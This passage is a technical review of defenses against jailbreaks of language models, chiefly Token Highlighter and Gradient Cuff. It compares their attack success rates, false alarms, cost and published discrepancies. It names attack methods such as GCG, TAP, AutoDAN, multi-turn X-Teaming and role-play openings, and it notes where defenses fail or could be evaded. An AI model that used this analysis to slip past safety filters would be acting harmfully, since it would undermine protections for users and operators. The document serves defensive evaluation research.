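The influence score was similarly stable in a different use. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to detect documents that an attacker had planted to make a question-answering system give a particular wrong answer. With four versions of an opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", their detection rate stayed between 87.5% and 88.3%.

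This stability may mean that the score measures agreement in general, regardless of wording. It may instead mean that the score measures how much a token affects the start of any answer, since "Here is" also opens many answers to harmless questions. Testing a neutral sentence or a refusal would help distinguish these explanations, but Hu and colleagues tried only agreeable sentences.

Work on images shows that a score of this kind can be misleading when answers share a common opening. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defends models that take images as input, by setting the most influential image tokens to zero. It proves that the gradient for the answer's first word barely distinguishes a manipulated image from a clean one if both would lead to the same first word. Its defense uses the gradient of an internal vector's length instead. Token Highlighter may have less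 of this problem because it scores a whole sentence rather than one word, but models often open their answers to harmless prompts agreeably too.

### Combination with Self-Reminder

Token Highlighter changes only the user's prompt, so an operator can combine it with a defense that changes the system prompt. Hu and colleagues added it to Self-Reminder on Vicuna:

| | ASR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
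| Self-Reminder alone | 42.7% | 0.684 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 36.2% | 0.653 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 | 24.8% | 0.599 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 2.3% | 0.536 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.328 |

They present the combination as an improvement on Self-Reminder, and it does have a lower ASR. But Token Highlighter alone, at its default settings, has a lower ASR and a higher win rate than the combination at β = 0.5 or 0.4. The combination is useful mainly to an operator who wants an ASR near 2% and will accept a win rate of 0.536, about 30% below that of undefended Vicuna.

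### Cost

Before the model answers, Token Highlighter runs one forward pass to compute the affirmation loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Writing an answer normally takes one forward pass per token, so these two passes add little time to a reply of several hundred tokens. However, the backward pass requires white-box access.

Storing gradients also takes memory. In their later paper, Hu and colleagues estimate that it doubles the memory a model needs, but they include gradients for the model's weights, which Token Highlighter doesn't use. A careful implementation should therefore need less.

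### Adaptive attacks

Hu and colleagues adapted GCG and TAP to Token Highlighter, giving the GCG version full knowledge of the defense. On Vicuna, adapting the attacks raised the ASR by 10 percentage points for GCG and 4 for TAP. On Llama, it raised the ASR by 2 points for GCG and 1 for TAP.

These increases are small, but TAP already succeeded 38% of the time on defended Vicuna, so the adapted version succeeds about 42% of the time. The tests also leave out the other four attacks, including PAIR, which gained the most from adaptation to Gradient Cuff. AutoDAN and AIM have very low ASRs at β = 0.3 but recover much of their success at β = 0.4, which suggests that the defense stops them by a narrow margin. An attacker who found variants slightly less sensitive to soft removal might recover much of that success too.

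### Do the highlights explain a jailbreak?

Hu and colleagues describe Token Highlighter as interpretable because it can show which tokens it weakened. In their three GCG examples, all the highlighted tokens lie inside the suffix. In their three TAP examples, the highlighted tokens come from role-play such as "You are a private investigator", story-telling, and instructions to begin with "Sure, here is".

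The GCG examples are unlikely to be a coincidence. If a prompt has 12 tokens of harmful request and 20 of suffix, eight tokens chosen at random would all fall in the suffix only about 1.2% of the time. The random-token control is stronger evidence, since it covers 600 prompts per model and measures what happens when the highlighted tokens lose influence. But Bastings and Filippova describe a weakness of all tests that erase part of an input, which is that the output may change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Shortening embeddings creates such an input, and if the model gives a confused answer, Llama Guard 2 can rate it as safe.

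Highlights are much less informative on harmless questions and on harmful requests without a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues found that in these prompts they fall on punctuation and words such as "How", "What" and "Please". Because the method always highlights the same share of tokens, the presence of highlights doesn't indicate an attack. A person has to recognize a suffix or a role-play in the highlighted text, and someone who can do that could probably recognize it without the highlights.

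Punctuation might be noise or might carry real information. Chen and colleagues had to exclude it when they looked for planted documents, because including it substantially increased false alarms. But *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a model's middle layers, the internal signal that leads to refusal can be present at a request's punctuation marks. A high score on a question mark could therefore reflect something that affects refusal, but the norm doesn't show whether it makes refusal more or less likely.

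The missing sign also limits how well the highlights can explain a refusal to the user, although Hu and colleagues recommend them for finding the tokens most responsible. The score measures how sensitive an agreeable opening is to each token, and the method computes it before altering the prompt. The highlights accurately show which tokens Token Highlighter weakened, but the model may have refused because of words the method left alone, such as the harmful request in front of a GCG suffix.

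## How the two methods compare with each other and with other defenses

In the paper that introduced Token Highlighter, Hu and colleagues tested it and Gradient Cuff on the same 600 jailbreaks per model, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: win rate | Llama: ASR | Llama: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 73.0% | 0.772 | 11.5% | 0.763 |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 0.698 | 1.8% | 0.747 |
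| Gradient Cuff | 40.8% | 0.738 | 1.7% | 0.741 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2% | 0.301 | 0.3% | 0.325 |
| SmoothLLM | 35.2% | 0.481 | 1.7% | 0.516 |
| Self-Reminder | 42.7% | 0.684 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Gradient Cuff's 40.8% on Vicuna comes from the paper's appendix and is the correct mean of the six results listed there. But in the main text, Hu and colleagues give 24.3%, and use it to calculate that Token Highlighter reduces the ASR by 20.7% more than Gradient Cuff does. With 40.8%, Token Highlighter's reduction would be 83% larger than Gradient Cuff's. The discrepancy is unexplained. An error in the result for AIM, the most successful attack against Gradient Cuff, can't account for it, because the mean would still be 27% if AIM had never succeeded.

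Gradient Cuff also ran with different settings than in its own paper. It used four random directions instead of ten, which reduced the calls from 110 to 50, and a μ of 0.25 instead of 0.02. Using fewer directions probably weakened it, since adding directions raised its TPR in the earlier experiments. Still, its mean ASR on the four attacks in both papers was 33.5% here and 33.8% in its own paper, although the judges differed. Its overall average is higher here mainly because of AIM, which succeeded 83% of the time.

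On Vicuna, Token Highlighter stopped 160 more jailbreaks than Gradient Cuff, and AutoDAN, AIM and Manyshot account for 155 of that difference. Against PAIR and TAP, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. The ranking also depends on β, the factor by which Token Highlighter shrinks embeddings. At β = 0.4 instead of 0.3, its ASR of 46.3% is higher than Gradient Cuff's, and its win rate of 0.751 is slightly higher. On Llama, the two methods let through 11 and 10 jailbreaks out of 600, too small a difference to favor either.

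Semantic Smoothing has the lowest ASR in the table on Vicuna, but its win rate is less than half of Token Highlighter's. Summarizing a prompt seems to help against TAP, which succeeded 20% of the time against Semantic Smoothing and 38% against Token Highlighter. This may be because a summary drops some of the role-play that TAP adds.

### Gradient Cuff in the 2025 survey

In their survey, Wang and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff and 12 other guardrails, counting prompt-checking and answer-checking versions as separate guardrails. They classified Token Highlighter but didn't test it. Their comparison is more independent than Hu and colleagues', although it includes SelfDefend, a guardrail that Wang and several coauthors had developed.

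The tests used Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, which are newer or larger than the models in the original experiments. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Several of the attacks were also not in Gradient Cuff's original experiments. IJP is a collection of jailbreaks found online, LLM-Fuzzer varies human-written templates, DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, and MultiJail uses Bengali. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread an attack over several conversation turns.

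| Attack | Llama-3: no defense | Llama-3: Gradient Cuff | Vicuna-13B: no defense | Vicuna-13B: Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 7.8% | 1.6% | 47.4% | 19.3% |
| GCG | 13.0% | 8.0% | 89.0% | 9.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 31.0% |
| TAP | 13.0% | 7.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49.0% | 36.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| DrAttack | 10.0% | 3.0% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.4% | 1.6% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
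| ActorAttack | 22.7% | 11.8% | 23.8% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 91.0% | 64.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| **Average ASR** | 23.7% | 14.8% | 64.9% | 41.1% |

As in the original paper, Gradient Cuff works well against GCG on Vicuna but much less well against readable attacks. On Vicuna-13B, TAP succeeded about as often with Gradient Cuff as without it, though on Llama-3 Gradient Cuff reduced TAP's ASR from 13% to 7%. On Llama-3, Gradient Cuff had the lowest ASR of the 13 guardrails against X-Teaming and the fourth-lowest on average. On Vicuna-13B, its average ASR was the eighth-lowest. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking on Vicuna to Gradient Cuff's reliance on the protected model's own safety training, which fits the difference between Llama and Vicuna in the original experiments.

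The 0% for MultiJail means that Gradient Cuff blocked all 315 Bengali prompts on Vicuna-13B. It doesn't show that Gradient Cuff can tell harmful Bengali prompts from harmless ones, because the harmless prompts in the tests were in English. Gradient Cuff might block ordinary Bengali questions too.

Gradient Cuff's false positive rate on AlpacaEval was 8.3%, the highest of any guardrail in the survey and well above the 2.2% and 3.4% in its own paper. Its delay was one of the two longest, while most guardrails added no more than half a second. It used almost no extra memory, whereas the original experiments needed about 16 GB more. Processing the noised copies one after another instead of in parallel would explain the low memory use, but would also lengthen the delay.

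### Both methods in the SelfGrader tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, tested both methods against a guardrail of their own. SelfGrader asks the protected model to grade a prompt, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and uses the probabilities of the number tokens instead of a written verdict. It does this once for harmfulness and once for harmlessness, giving average grades s₊ and s₋, and combines them:

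s = ½ s₊ + ½ (100 − s₋)

If a prompt gets 80 for harmfulness and 30 for harmlessness, s is 75. SelfGrader blocks any prompt that scores above 50. Like Gradient Cuff, it needs no additional model, but it requires only two short queries.

Zhang and colleagues used six attacks from Wang and colleagues' collection: IJP, GCG, AutoDAN, DrAttack, MultiJail and ActorAttack. FPR is the average over four sets of harmless prompts, covering general instructions, mathematics, programming, and questions that sound harmful but aren't.

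| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR: no defense | 10.0% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 54.9% |
| ASR: Gradient Cuff | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.1% | incomplete |
| ASR: Token Highlighter | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 24.4% |
| ASR: SelfGrader | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| FPR: Gradient Cuff | 25.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| FPR: Token Highlighter | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
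| FPR: SelfGrader | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Added delay: Gradient Cuff | 39.8 s | 80.7 s | 73.7 s | 40.6 s |
| Added delay: Token Highlighter | 27.8 s | 25.4 s | 12.8 s | 24.8 s |

On Vicuna-13B, Gradient Cuff ran out of memory during the IJP test. Its mean ASR on the other five attacks was 17.1%, compared with 25.5% for Token Highlighter. Hu and colleagues' comparison found the opposite order. AutoDAN was an exception, succeeding 56% of the time against Gradient Cuff and 29% against Token Highlighter. The original papers also found AutoDAN to be one of the hardest attacks for Gradient Cuff to stop and one of the easiest for Token Highlighter.

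Token Highlighter's FPR of 99% is hard to believe. The method alters prompts without blocking any, so a false positive would have to mean that the model refused a harmless prompt. But in the original experiments, Vicuna-7B with Token Highlighter won about 70% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, which would be impossible if it refused nearly every question. Counting every altered prompt as blocked wouldn't explain the result either, because almost no jailbreaks would then have passed. Zhang and colleagues report that 88% passed on Vicuna-13B and all of them passed on Qwen3.5. A method that refuses harmless prompts but passes jailbreaks would be worse than chance, so a problem with the scoring or the implementation seems more likely.

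Token Highlighter's running time and memory use are puzzling too. It needs one forward and one backward pass before the model answers, which shouldn't take 13 to 28 seconds on a model that normally answers within ten. It used about 29 GB of extra memory on every model, even though one of them has nearly twice as many parameters as another. Computing gradients does take a lot of memory, so high memory use is at least consistent with the original method. Gradient Cuff used much less extra memory, between 1.4 and 2.8 GB.

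Qwen3.5 almost never gave a harmful answer, so it presumably declined most of the jailbreaks. Gradient Cuff should then have blocked many of them at its sampling stage, which rejects a prompt if most of ten answers are refusals, but it blocked none. This may be because its list of refusal phrases doesn't match how Qwen3.5 declines requests. If so, an operator would need to update the list for each new model.

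Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method and had less reason to tune those rivals carefully. Still, Gradient Cuff did slightly better than SelfGrader against three adaptive attacks on Llama-3 (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming), with an average ASR of 2.0% compared with 2.7%. Gradient Cuff took about 27 seconds per prompt, and SelfGrader took 1.2.

### Why two teams got different results for Gradient Cuff

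The two teams' figures for Gradient Cuff differ greatly even on the same model. In both sets of tests, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded 49% of the time and X-Teaming 91% against undefended Llama-3. With Gradient Cuff, those rates fell to 36% and 64% in the survey, but to 0% and 1% in the SelfGrader paper.

| Llama-3 with Gradient Cuff | Survey | SelfGrader paper |
|---|---|---|
| ASR: LLM-Fuzzer | 36.0% | 0.0% |
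| ASR: X-Teaming | 64.0% | 1.0% |
| ASR: ActorAttack | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| FPR: AlpacaEval | 8.3% | 24.1% |

A difference in thresholds would explain the general pattern. A lower threshold blocks more jailbreaks but also more harmless prompts, and the SelfGrader paper reports both a lower ASR and a higher FPR. If the thresholds did differ, each paper's figures describe the detector at only one level of strictness.

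Statistics offers a useful way to think about this. Pin-Yu Chen, who worked on both defenses, framed jailbreak detection in 2025 as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis H₀ is that a prompt is harmless, and the alternative H₁ is that it is a jailbreak. The detector calculates a score S(x) and rejects H₀ if the score exceeds a threshold t. Then

FPR = P(S(x) > t | H₀) and TPR = P(S(x) > t | H₁)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at a given FPR compares a prompt's likelihoods under the two hypotheses. This requires knowing the distribution under H₁, which nobody does because attackers choose the jailbreaks and can change them. Gradient Cuff doesn't need that distribution to set its threshold. It uses only harmless prompts, which should keep the FPR on similar prompts near its target whatever attackers do.

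Calibration controls the false positive rate only on prompts like the ones used for calibration. In the SelfGrader tests on Llama-3, Gradient Cuff blocked 10% of the harmless questions that sound harmful, 15% of the mathematics problems and 51% of the programming tasks. Calibration doesn't control the true positive rate, because that depends on the attack.

Gradient Cuff's score also contains random noise. Over four runs on Llama-3, the ASR of GCG averaged 7.3% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the share of Bengali jailbreaks that passed averaged 16.1% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. SelfGrader gave the same results every time because it calculates probabilities without sampling answers.

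### Token Highlighter on newer models, and the role of attention

The best evidence on Token Highlighter with newer models comes from its own developers. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu and colleagues collected prompts that had already jailbroken four models and measured how many still worked with the defense. The ASR without a defense is therefore 100%. They judged success with a classifier from HarmBench, a test suite for attacks on language models.

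| | ASR with Token Highlighter | Win rate with Token Highlighter | Win rate with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 0.874 | 0.871 |

Token Highlighter stopped about half of the successful jailbreaks on average and hardly affected the answers to ordinary questions. The win rate on Qwen2.5 is further evidence against the 99% FPR in the SelfGrader paper, which tests the same model and includes the same AlpacaEval questions. Hu and colleagues used β = 0.5 for all four models because, of the three values they tried, it brought the ASR closest to that of a new defense they were proposing. On Vicuna-7B this setting had also preserved the win rate but let most jailbreaks through, so a smaller β would probably have stopped more jailbreaks here and made the answers somewhat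 less useful.

The paper's main purpose is to explain why such defenses work. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, known as attention, that determines how much that token contributes. Hu and colleagues add up the weights on the harmful request and compare the total with and without the surrounding jailbreak:

attention rate = attention to the request within the jailbreak / attention to the request alone

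If a request receives 30% of the attention alone and 9% within a jailbreak, the rate is 0.3. The calculation covers every attention head in the model. On Gemma-2, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG attack to about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with AutoDAN and many-shot prompts. As they replaced more of the jailbreak text with the letter "x", attention to the request rose and the ASR fell.

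Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM had the same two effects, and both effects grew as the defenses became stronger. On this account, weakening a jailbreak's tokens lets the model give more weight to the harmful request, which makes its safety training more likely to take effect. But the evidence is mostly correlational. Shrinking a suffix's embeddings or replacing its text changes the model's input as well as its attention, and either change could stop the jailbreak.

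Hu and colleagues' new defense, Attention Sharpening, is a more direct test because it does not change the prompt. It divides the attention scores by a number T below 1 before the model converts them into weights, which increases the differences between the scores. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would normally get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but at T = 0.4 they get 0.92 and 0.08. Attention Sharpening lowered the average ASR on the four models to 51%, about the same as Token Highlighter's 48%, with no extra computation.

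This still doesn't settle the question, because sharpening could lower the ASR without restoring any attention to the request. Hu and colleagues note that it may focus the model on the jailbreak text instead, and the attack would then fail because the model misses what the attacker wanted.

### Other signals, and models trained as guards

Many other defenses also look for signs of a jailbreak inside the protected model, but they use different signals and respond in different ways.

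| Method | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Refusals of a prompt and its noised copies | Blocks the prompt |
| Token Highlighter | Effect of each token on an agreeable opening | Weakens some tokens |
| GradSafe | Gradients for selected model weights | Blocks the prompt |
| SelfGrader | Probabilities of number tokens | Blocks the prompt |
| Circuit Breaking | Internal states while the model answers | Interrupts a harmful answer |
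| Trained guard models | Text of the prompt, the answer or both | Blocks the prompt or answer |

GradSafe, which Yueqi Xie and colleagues published in 2024, is the closest relative of Token Highlighter. It also pairs the prompt with an agreeable response and calculates a gradient, but with respect to the model's weights instead of the prompt's embeddings. It then measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the directions for known unsafe prompts. Gradient-Controlled Decoding, a related method, adds a refusal as a second point of comparison. Using gradients doesn't guarantee a good detector. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GradSafe barely lowered the average ASR, from 23.7% to 22.4% on Llama-3 and from 64.9% to 63.9% on Vicuna-13B.

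Guard models work differently because developers train them to judge text. Llama Guard assigns unsafe text to a category of harm, WildGuard judges prompts, answers and refusals, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. These models don't depend on how well the protected model refuses. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, switching from Llama-3 to Vicuna-13B raised the average ASR only from 13.5% to 15.6% with GuardReasoner checking prompts, but from 14.8% to 41.1% with Gradient Cuff. Llama Guard, though also trained to judge text, did worse than Gradient Cuff on both models.

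Choosing which text to check also involves a trade-off. A guard that checks only prompts can stop a request before the model processes it. A guard that also checks the answer must run after the model responds, but it has more information and raises fewer false alarms. On harmless questions that sound harmful, WildGuard's FPR was above 10% when it checked only prompts and below 5% when it checked answers too. An operator can use both kinds of check. Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025, screen a model's inputs and outputs using classifiers based on written safety principles.

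Tests on 7B models barely cover the requirements of a public service. Its harmless prompts include code, mathematics and many languages, and the operator has to pay for a defense's extra computation on each one. Gradient Cuff's 110 additional answers per prompt would be a large expense, while a guard model usually reads the text once. Token Highlighter is much cheaper to run, but any loss of answer quality would affect all users.

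Multi-turn attacks are another weak point, which trained guards share. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns and revises it along the way, succeeded at least 90% of the time on both protected models against every version of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner in the survey, including some that check the model's answers as well as the user's prompts. Gradient Cuff did better on Llama-3, where the attack succeeded 64% of the time, but no better than the trained guards on Vicuna-13B.
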